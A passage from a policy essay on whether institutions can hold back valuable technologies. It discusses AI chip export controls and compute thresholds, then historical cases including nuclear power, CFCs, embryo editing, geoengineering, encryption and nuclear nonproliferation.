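A more serious argument is that scarcity led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and gave Chinese chipmakers customers. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, the company that hosts many of the world's open models, notes that the controls coincided with faster chip production in China. It also says the shortage probably prompted many of the techniques that Chinese developers have since published. American Action Forum, an American think tank, points to the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

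Scarcity probably did push Chinese developers towards efficiency, but it is doubtful that this helped them more than having the chips would have, since testing new methods also takes compute. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to discover improvements faster. When Chinese developers publish their techniques, American ones can use them too, on many more chips. The controls may even have made AI as a whole advance slightly faster while leaving China further behind. They were meant to change who has the most capable AI, and they could succeed at that without delaying AI development overall.

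The argument about domestic chips is stronger over a longer period. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls aren't the only reason it is building one. But if they made Huawei competitive several years earlier, they will have increased the American lead now while reducing American leverage later. Huawei's small output suggests that this has not happened yet.

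### Thresholds that use compute to decide who is covered

Some laws use compute as a measure without limiting it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶, the same number as President Biden's revoked executive order. The only consequence of exceeding a threshold is extra duties for the developer, so the thresholds mainly affect which companies have to test, report or explain what they do.

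Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can estimate compute before a training run begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But the thresholds are useful only as long as compute tracks capability, and Caputo argued in early 2025 that it was ceasing to do so. If companies improved models by letting them reason for longer, a model could become more dangerous without any increase in its pretraining compute. He also pointed out that the EU's rules cover "models", while the risk may come from systems and agents built around them. A Commission official could still designate a dangerous model that fell below the threshold, but would need to know about it first. That is easy when a few big companies lead the field, but much harder when dozens of smaller ones are close behind.

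His objection is weaker now that pretraining has recovered, at least at OpenAI. It also applies less to California's law, which counts compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though it still applies to inference.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, even if pretraining continues to work. Suppose a model needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some dangerous capability, and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of three each year. Three years later, a developer can reach the same capability with 10²⁵ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the presumption no longer applies. Meanwhile, the largest training runs have grown far beyond the EU threshold, with Grok 4 using roughly 50 times as much compute. The rule therefore reliably covers frontier models but gradually misses new models that match the capabilities of earlier frontier models.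 Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover many harmless models as well. A threshold works better as a first filter, with tests of what a model can do to catch the cases it misses.

### Land and electricity

Data centres need land, permits and a grid connection, which gives influence to institutions that don't otherwise deal with AI. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, and some local governments have temporarily banned building them. Rhodium Group describes a growing backlash against data-centre construction around the November midterm elections.

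These measures can decide whether a town gets a data centre, but their effect on AI depends on whether the project moves elsewhere. Suppose a state pauses data centre projects, most of them move, and developers end up with 5 per cent less compute than they would otherwise have had. With compute growing 2.5x a year, they would make up the difference in about three weeks. If the whole country paused and developers ended up with half as much, it would take them about nine months. Counting cancelled projects without the sites that replaced them would therefore overstate the effect of a local moratorium.

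The rental rule may weaken local limits further. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours, largely to serve Chinese customers who may soon have to leave. Mint reports that operators are looking for American tenants instead. One operator, Aolani, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. If enough American companies sign, American developers will be able to use chips in Southeast Asia that they lacked the room or power to run at home.

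## When have institutions held back a technology that would have paid?

The chip controls are only four years old, so they can't yet show whether institutions can hold back a profitable technology for decades. Older technologies offer a longer record. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern about harms that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's studies of nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials for vaccines. Because the project looks only for restraint that worked, it can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds.

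In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) estimates the value at stake in the three cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars. He is mainly unsure who could have captured that value. Cleaner air is worth a lot to a city, for example, but a power company can't charge for it. So he can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or to $1 trillion.

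### Nuclear power in the United States, France and Italy

The nuclear study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates what the United States gave up through its regulation of nuclear power. If reactors under lighter regulation could supply a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, for $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal, Americans would save $16 billion a year, and about 20,000 fewer people would die each year from air pollution. Compared with gas, the direct saving would be close to zero. The $20 figure is uncertain because it rests partly on South Korea's low construction costs, which nobody has independently audited.

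American regulators made nuclear power slow and expensive to build, though they never banned it. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out finished work. In 1971 a court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that reactors needed full environmental reviews, and licensing stopped for two years. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators paused licensing again and added hundreds of requirements. According to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, utilities cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982, and nobody started building a new plant between 1978 and 2013.

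Delay can make a reactor unprofitable even if it changes nothing else. If a company spends evenly over T years and borrows at an interest rate r, its total cost is the cost without interest multiplied by

(eʳᵀ − 1) / (rT).

If spending is spread evenly over construction and interest compounds continuously at 10 per cent a year, a plant that takes five years to build costs 1.30 times as much as its labour and materials, and one that takes fourteen years costs 2.18 times as much. The slower plant costs 68 per cent more, even with the same labour and materials.

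France took the opposite course. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced the Messmer Plan without public or parliamentary debate. The plan moved most of the country's electricity to nuclear power, and reactors now supply about 70 per cent. In Italy, voters decided the matter. In a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, 70 to 80 per cent took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A pro-nuclear government elected in 2008 claimed that the phase-out had cost the country over €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, months after the Fukushima accident.

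Italy is a better comparison with France than the United States is, because neither Italy nor France had much oil or coal. Without the referendums, Italy would probably have kept its four nuclear plants running longer and might have built more. It would not necessarily have built as many as France, which had a powerful state utility and a government that could act without anyone else's approval.

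The dates of Italy's two votes suggest that accidents matter a great deal. Korzekwa is more cautious, because opponents of a technology cite famous accidents whatever their real reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much of the opposition the accidents caused. In the United States, 40 per cent of the reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident, as Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*.

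### Whether regulation made American reactors ten times as expensive

Korzekwa says that safety oversight raised the cost of building American nuclear plants tenfold. The closest figure in AI Impacts' nuclear study is a ninefold rise in cost between reactors begun in the 1960s and those begun in the late 1970s. Regulation accounts for that whole rise only if nothing else pushed costs up.

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled the largest dataset, covering 349 reactors in seven countries. They compared "overnight" costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest to pay. Costs rose much more slowly in most other countries than in the United States, and they concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

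In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus blames regulation for much of the rise in American reactor costs, though he accepts that inflation and a lack of standard designs contributed. Reactors completed under the rules that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling cost about 25 per cent more than earlier ones. Those under construction during the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it. Even if regulation caused all of both increases, it would have multiplied costs by only about 3.5.

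A 1980 study that IFP cites gives a higher figure for the earlier period, estimating that new regulation between the late 1960s and mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176 per cent, also a factor of about 2.8. The two increases overlap, because many plants finished after the accident had begun construction under the rules of the mid-1970s, so multiplying the two factors to get nearly 8 counts some of the increase twice.

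*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes 72 per cent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. For one component, the airtight containment building around the reactor, inspections and other direct safety interventions on site accounted for about 30 per cent of the rise in cost from 1976 to 2017. The rest came from redesign and from less productive work, some of it due to crews waiting for tools and materials.

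IFP applies the 30 per cent to whole plants, but the direct costs that Eash-Gates and colleagues analysed were only 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. If the same share held for a plant whose cost rose from $1,000 to $9,000 per kilowatt, regulation would account for $2,400 of the rise. Without regulation the plant would still have cost $6,600 per kilowatt, so regulation would have multiplied its cost by only about 1.4. That estimate is probably too low, because many new rules came before 1976 and rules can also cause redesign and demoralise workers.

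Other evidence points to causes of rising nuclear costs besides regulation. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found costs rose 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968, before most of the new rules, and some of the same pressures affected coal and oil plants. St Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, yet its builders finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, while the most expensive plants under the same national regulator cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

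Koomey and colleagues object that the international comparison leaves out interest, which hides much of the cost of slow construction. The French figures also omit €10 billion of engineering and other costs, and with interest included the programme cost €106 billion rather than €73 billion. The figures for South Korea, the only country where costs clearly fell in the modern era, come from its own nuclear utility. These are good reasons to doubt that nuclear power is naturally cheap. But the gap between France and the United States remains, because adding 45 per cent to the French total is small next to a ninefold increase.

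A factor of two or three therefore fits the evidence better than a factor of ten. Nobody can give a precise figure because the effect of rules is hard to separate from that of poor management and design, as the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* points out. Some rules also responded to real dangers, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But even a factor of two can be decisive when coal or gas is available at a similar price.

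Korzekwa adds that restricting a technology can keep it expensive, because manufacturers usually cut costs as they gain practice. This effect is probably small for reactors. Industry guidelines assume that costs fall about 6 per cent each time total capacity doubles. At that rate, if Americans had built four times as many reactors, the last ones would have been only 12 per cent cheaper (0.94² = 0.88). In fact, costs rose for all four of the common American designs as utilities built more of them. Limits on deployment matter more for mass-produced goods. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, making four times as many cuts it by 36 per cent.

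### Chlorofluorocarbons

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. CFCs were cheap, stable and not very toxic, and chemical companies such as DuPont, the largest producer, made steady profits from them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

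The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but world production recovered in the 1980s as other uses grew. DuPont stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century, and in 1990 they agreed to a complete phase-out.

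The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a government could not expect to gain much by refusing to sign and exporting to everyone else. Richer countries later paid into a fund to help poorer ones change their equipment. Producers also had a reason to cooperate, since they could charge more for patented replacements than for CFCs, which many companies made. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

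The scientists' early warning and the treaty seem to have made an enormous difference. In 2009 researchers led by NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In their simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer had disappeared by 2065. Individual countries might have acted without a treaty, as the United States did in 1978, and producers might eventually have switched to substitutes. But users had little reason to pay more for a substitute when the damage from their refrigerators was spread across the whole world.

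### Human cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Fertility clinics could have hoped to sell cloning to couples who had no other way to have a genetically related child. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe adopted a ban in 1998, and many countries made human cloning a crime. The United States never passed a federal ban, though the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt.

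No cloned human baby has been confirmed, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Rules against human cloning probably prevented some attempts, but perhaps not many, because Dolly was the only lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and few doctors would want to take such risks with children.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, is a better test because it is technically easier. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress has blocked the drug regulator from considering applications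 since the end of 2015.

The restraint did not prevent the first births, but it seems to have prevented a market in embryo editing. Korzekwa thinks social norms are strongest when they support a rule that somebody can enforce, and He's case fits this. Scientific disapproval alone had not stopped him. Since his conviction, anyone thinking of copying him has had to expect to lose both career and freedom, and the only further birth anyone has confirmed is a third child from his own project. Without these rules, some clinics would probably now offer embryo editing to couples with inherited diseases, though perhaps not to many.

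### Research on solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The geoengineering study in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. However, a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, or 1 per cent of the benefit at most, and would take most of the blame if harmful weather followed.

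Scientists did more than regulators to hold back solar geoengineering. Before 2006 they treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a highly respected atmospheric chemist, published an article that took the idea seriously, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Field experiments remained rare. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, so funding was scarce, and small environmental groups campaigned against individual projects. AI Impacts counts two attempts at outdoor experiments of this kind between 2010 and early 2023, and neither took place.

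At a UN meeting in Japan in October 2010, countries adopted a non-binding decision to restrict geoengineering, with an exception for small-scale research. Common Dreams (2010) overstated the decision when it reported that 193 countries had adopted a moratorium on geoengineering experiments. No treaty exists specifically for geoengineering, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed.

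Blocking research can also block use, since governments don't want to deploy something before scientists have measured its risks, which requires experiments. Without the opposition, researchers would very probably have run small outdoor tests by now, but it is much less certain that any government would have gone on to cool the planet. Even the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor explains the lack of experiments differently, saying that small tests may not reveal what would happen at full scale.

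A taboo like this works best while a field is small and a few respected people can set its limits. Korzekwa doubts it would work for AI, where many researchers have already built their careers.

### Human challenge trials for vaccines

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they get an answer sooner by deliberately infecting a much smaller number. Freethink's *Volunteers were purposefully infected with COVID-19. Was it worth it?* recounts how, early in the pandemic, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed using such trials to speed up vaccine development. About 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to set up these trials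 in 2020 and 2021, but the first trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Ethics committees and drug regulators had the power to refuse. In the United States, Congress created today's system of institutional review boards in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. A board must approve research on people before it begins. According to AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023), boards do not have to justify their decisions, and nobody can appeal against them. People blame a board for approving a harmful study, but rarely praise it for approving a useful one or blame it for refusing one.

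A little algebra shows how much caution this can produce. Let p be the probability that a study does harm H, and suppose that otherwise it brings a benefit B. If the board receives a share g of the credit and a share h of the blame, it does best to approve only when

g(1 − p)B > hpH.

If B and H are equal, society gains on average from any study with p below 50 per cent. A board that gets 20 times as much blame as credit will approve a study only if p is below 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. It can therefore reject studies that would benefit society on average, even if it is completely sincere and has no information that others lack.

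AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months. This would have saved the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives by one method, or about 20,000 lives by another that compares deaths before and after the vaccines arrived. Pfizer or Moderna might have earned billions in extra profit, but Korzekwa isn't sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and the companies might only have made the same sales earlier.

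Even the two months are doubtful. AI Impacts assumes that scientists could have finished preparing by July 2020, but reports that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and eight at best. Researchers published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have produced results in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced theirs. The boards' caution may have done much less harm than the headline figures suggest. Saving more time would have required faster preparation or a much riskier method, such as exposing volunteers to people who were ill.

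### Applying the determinist reply

Barnett and colleagues would say that people can give up a technology if it has a good substitute or if its advantage comes slowly, so each case needs to be checked for both.

| Technology | Closest substitute | When an adopter would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Coal and gas | Years after ordering a plant |
| CFCs | Few ready ones for many uses in 1987 | At once, but by a modest amount |
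| Cloning and embryo editing | Embryo testing, donor eggs or sperm | Parents within a year, countries after decades |
| Solar geoengineering | Cutting emissions, adapting to heat | Within months or years, along with everyone else |
| Challenge trials | Ordinary trials | Within months |

The limits on cloning and embryo editing don't show that institutions can resist strong competitive pressure. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already choose among tested embryos, and cloned babies would have given no country a military or economic advantage for decades. The limits on challenge trials don't show it either, because ordinary trials produced the same vaccines within the year. The governments that felt the most pressure to be first found another way to save time. Russia, for example, approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before large trials had finished.

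Nuclear power is a partial example. Gas and coal, along with electricity imported from France, help explain how Italy could afford to close its reactors. But France could have bought gas too. Substitutes made it affordable to give up nuclear power, and political decisions determined which country did so. Institutions can therefore decide whether a country uses a technology, although they did not stop nuclear power from spreading elsewhere.

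Solar geoengineering is still an example of restraint, but only in research. Korzekwa isn't surprised that no country has deployed it yet, since warming is not yet very expensive and the particles would act quickly once used. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, adds that wealth and better infrastructure already limit the harm from extreme weather, which would make adaptation a partial substitute. But these points don't explain why scientists didn't run cheap experiments that might have been very useful later. Countries also had no competitive reason to go first, because cooling the planet would help their rivals too.

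CFCs are the strongest example of institutions holding back a profitable technology. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, substitutes for many uses weren't ready, and DuPont had largely stopped looking for them. Companies developed them once the rules made a market likely. Regulation is therefore a large part of why the substitutes arrived when they did, which weakens the determinist argument that the treaty succeeded because of them. Still, CFCs never gave any country the overwhelming advantage that Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

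None of the five technologies both gave a fast, decisive advantage over rivals and lacked a good substitute. The cases therefore don't test Barnett and colleagues' narrow claim, but they do refute the broader idea that institutions can't stop people from using a valuable technology.

### How long restraint lasts

Support for nuclear power has returned, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. C3 News Mag, an advocacy magazine, reports that Constellation Energy will reopen the Three Mile Island plant and sell all its output to Microsoft, while Amazon is investing in small reactors. The Three Mile Island reactor, a different one from the reactor that melted down, ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money. Its return therefore reflects higher demand for electricity more than a change in the rules. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in 2025,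 and Italy's government approved a bill that would allow reactors again, almost 40 years after the country's first referendum on nuclear power.

But popular support doesn't quickly restore an industry. Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, thought high construction costs gave an earlier revival poor prospects even before Fukushima. The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion. A government review cited in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* blamed incomplete designs, faulty components and a workforce that had lost its experience during a 30-year gap. Restraint can therefore outlast the opposition that caused it, because people forget how to build the technology. The second Vogtle reactor was cheaper than the first, which suggests that they can relearn.

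The restraint on geoengineering is weakening faster. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for research including small outdoor experiments. That year, more than 40 experts warned that geoengineering was very unlikely to work and would probably be dangerous, but Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, finds some scientists becoming more open to it as climate forecasts worsen. Florida, however, has made it a crime to release chemicals to alter the weather or climate. The norm against geoengineering lasted while the technology had little immediate value, but it may not last once growing damage from warming makes a government badly want to use it.

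The CFC ban has also had a serious violation. Atmospheric monitoring showed that emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, although countries had reported that they no longer made the gas. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the findings became public and China tightened enforcement. By then manufacturers almost everywhere had changed their factories and products, so few companies had anything to gain from returning to CFCs.

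## When has control failed, and what separates those cases from the successes?

In support of determinism, Barnett and colleagues cite four controls that fell short of their aims: Catholic monarchies' censorship of the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting machinery, American restrictions on encryption, and controls on nuclear weapons. A control can fall short by having no effect, by delaying a technology without stopping it, or by changing who benefits. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which isn't on their list, is a clearer failure of control than any of the four.

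### Censorship of printing

Martin Luther began his challenge to the Catholic Church in 1517, and printers spread his writings far beyond his city. Catholic authorities responded with indexes of forbidden books and authors. The University of Paris issued the first formal one in 1544. Barnett and colleagues point out that censorship did not stop Protestantism from growing.

Indexes of banned books kept forbidden authors out of print in many places. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, compared listed authors with unlisted ones before and after each index, in cities within 500 kilometres of where it was issued. Before the Paris index, an author about to be listed had a 2.3 per cent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or about two-thirds. The fall was larger in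 French cities (2.1 points) than in nearby cities outside France (1.3 points).

Timing mattered as well. The early indexes of Paris and Venice reduced the printing of works by Protestant authors, but the later ones that Becker and colleagues tested, starting with Rome's in 1559, had no measurable effect. By then many Protestant towns had presses the Church could not reach, and those towns printed a disproportionate number of the forbidden books.

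The Spanish index also had little measurable effect, but probably for the opposite reason. The Inquisition had pursued authors and printers for decades before the index appeared, and Spanish printers had hardly ever published the leading Protestants. A comparison of printing before and after the index therefore shows almost no change, even though control in Spain was unusually strict.

Censorship also affected what scholars chose to study. *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) presents a model of Italian scholars from 1400 to 1750. In the model, censoring 18 per cent of nonconformist books cut the share of nonconformist authors from 52 to 29 per cent. Without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been an estimated 43 per cent higher. About half of the loss came from talented people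 moving to safer subjects. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but library records show the decline directly. The median published scholar in Italy had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the median in Britain and Ireland rose from 77 to 137.

Censorship failed to protect the Church's monopoly on religion, but it influenced where printers worked and what Italian scholars wrote. As a result, much of the benefit of printing probably went to Protestant countries.

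### Britain's ban on exporting machines and skilled workers

*British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) counts ten major laws that the British and Irish parliaments passed between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. Under an Irish act of 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Parliament repealed many of the rules in 1824 and 1825 but kept controls on machinery exports until 1843.

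People got around the laws in many ways. Samuel Slater decided to leave Derbyshire for America after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded a man for building a textile machine, and he later set up a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom on a visit to Britain in 1810–11. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it against discovery. Drawing on government records, Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce by the end.

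The laws may still have delayed the technology's spread, especially while it depended on people who knew how to use the machines. In 1783 somebody shipped a spinning mule, then one of the most advanced spinning machines, to Philadelphia, but the mechanic there could not assemble it. As late as 1824, British manufacturers told Parliament that foreigners could not copy a machine from drawings or even from a model. London engineers disagreed, perhaps because they had better metal-cutting tools and overestimated how many foreigners had them too.

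French patents give a rough measure of the flow of ideas from Britain to France. In *British-French Technology Transfer from the Revolution to Louis Philippe (1791–1844)*, Nuvolari, Tortorici and Vasta (2023) report that people living in the United Kingdom took out only 2 patents in France between 1791 and 1815, about 162 between 1816 and 1830, and 680 between 1831 and 1844. The first figure is low largely because the two countries were at war. But the annual rate then rose from about 11 to 49 while Britain still restricted machinery exports, so the restrictions didn't stop inventors from selling their ideas abroad. Nuvolari and colleagues nevertheless think British laws "severely disrupted" the transfer of technology until 1843. Patent counts can't settle whether they did, because a patent only describes an invention, and a French factory also needed machines and people who could run them.

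The ban also hurt Britain. The mathematician Charles Babbage complained in *On the Exportation of Machinery* that it sacrificed the interests of machine makers. The ban may also have given foreigners a reason to build their own machines, though the best evidence for this comes from a different barrier, Napoleon's blockade of British trade. Nuvolari and colleagues cite a study that found the blockade helped mechanised cotton spinning expand in France.

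The ban therefore probably delayed France and the United States, but nobody knows by how many years, and it did not keep British technology in Britain.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In the best-known case, prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the matter in 1996 without charging him, although Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers.

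In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would hold a copy of each key so that police with legal authority could listen in. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted a phone that the government could unlock. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government a usable key. The administration had largely given up on the chip by 1996.

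The export rules lasted longer and had more effect. Until the government relaxed them in 2000, American companies often sold a strong version of their software at home and a weak one abroad. The weak version typically used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so trying every 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as much work. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on his institute's computers.

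Anyone determined to get strong encryption could download it, so the rules failed to keep it from foreign governments and criminals. But for most of a decade they weakened the protection that millions of ordinary users had. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could make many websites use the old weak keys because the sites' software still supported them.

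### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

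*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, by the nuclear security organisation NTI, lists three things that help make an agreement viable: being able to detect a serious violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, so it was weak on all three. Korzekwa names the Soviet biological weapons programme as his best example of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical.

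The treaty therefore failed to stop the Soviet programme. But the case fits poorly with the determinists' argument about substitutes, because the Soviet Union continued even though it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. It also fits poorly with the competition view, because President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States suffered no defeat for giving up a weapon that its main rival kept. American nuclear weapons probably made it much easier to give up biological ones.

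### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although dozens could build them, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Determinists emphasise that the bomb arrived and spread despite efforts to limit it, while supporters of arms control emphasise how few countries have it. These are different outcomes, and institutions may have had a lot of influence over who got the bomb even though they did not prevent it from arriving.

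Kennedy was expressing a fear rather than estimating what would happen without a treaty, so his figure can't measure that influence. Researchers have tried to make a better comparison using the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, which agreed to work towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

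CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), while the other seven found mixed results or no clear link. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance per year of pursuing nuclear weapons, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. If those chances stayed constant for 20 years, 75 per cent of non-members would pursue them at some point (1 − 0.9335²⁰), compared with 20 per cent of members.

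Countries choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so members may have been less interested in the bomb to begin with. Suppose 80 countries don't want the bomb and all of them sign, while 20 do want it and half of them sign. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, so half of the countries that want the bomb try to build it whether or not they signed. Then 5 of the 90 members try, or about 6 per cent, compared with 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50 per cent. The treaty would seem to cut the risk ninefold even though it had no effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu's matching reduces this problem but can't remove it, because governments hide their interest in weapons. Their tests suggest that the hidden differences between members and non-members would have to be large to reverse the result.

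No country has built a nuclear weapon while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections, though Iraq came close. In 1991 investigators found that it had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a bomb. The agency then began looking for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones, but it still missed a reactor in Syria, which Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the treaty before its first test in 2006. The treaty cannot enforce itself, but it may have helped because its inspections gave other governments information they could act on with sanctions or force.

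Security guarantees probably mattered too, especially for American allies. Early critics complained that the treaty itself offered too little protection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. South Korea began working towards a bomb in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay, and gave up after Washington threatened the alliance. It also ratified the NPT in 1975, under much the same pressure, so we can't use its case to separate the effect of the treaty from that of the alliance. CSIS finds a model by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman convincing, in which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to restrain their own allies. But the treaty has outlasted the Cold War by more than 30 years, so superpower pressure can't be the whole explanation.

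Export controls aim to keep bomb-making materials and equipment away from countries that want them. Studies by Matthew Kroenig and by Matthew Fuhrmann link foreign nuclear assistance to the spread of weapons, which suggests that withholding it helps. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, and supplier countries tightened their rules afterwards. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who had taken enrichment designs from the Netherlands, still sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication lists private suppliers and weak export controls among the threats to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Export controls probably made bombs more expensive and delayed their spread, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

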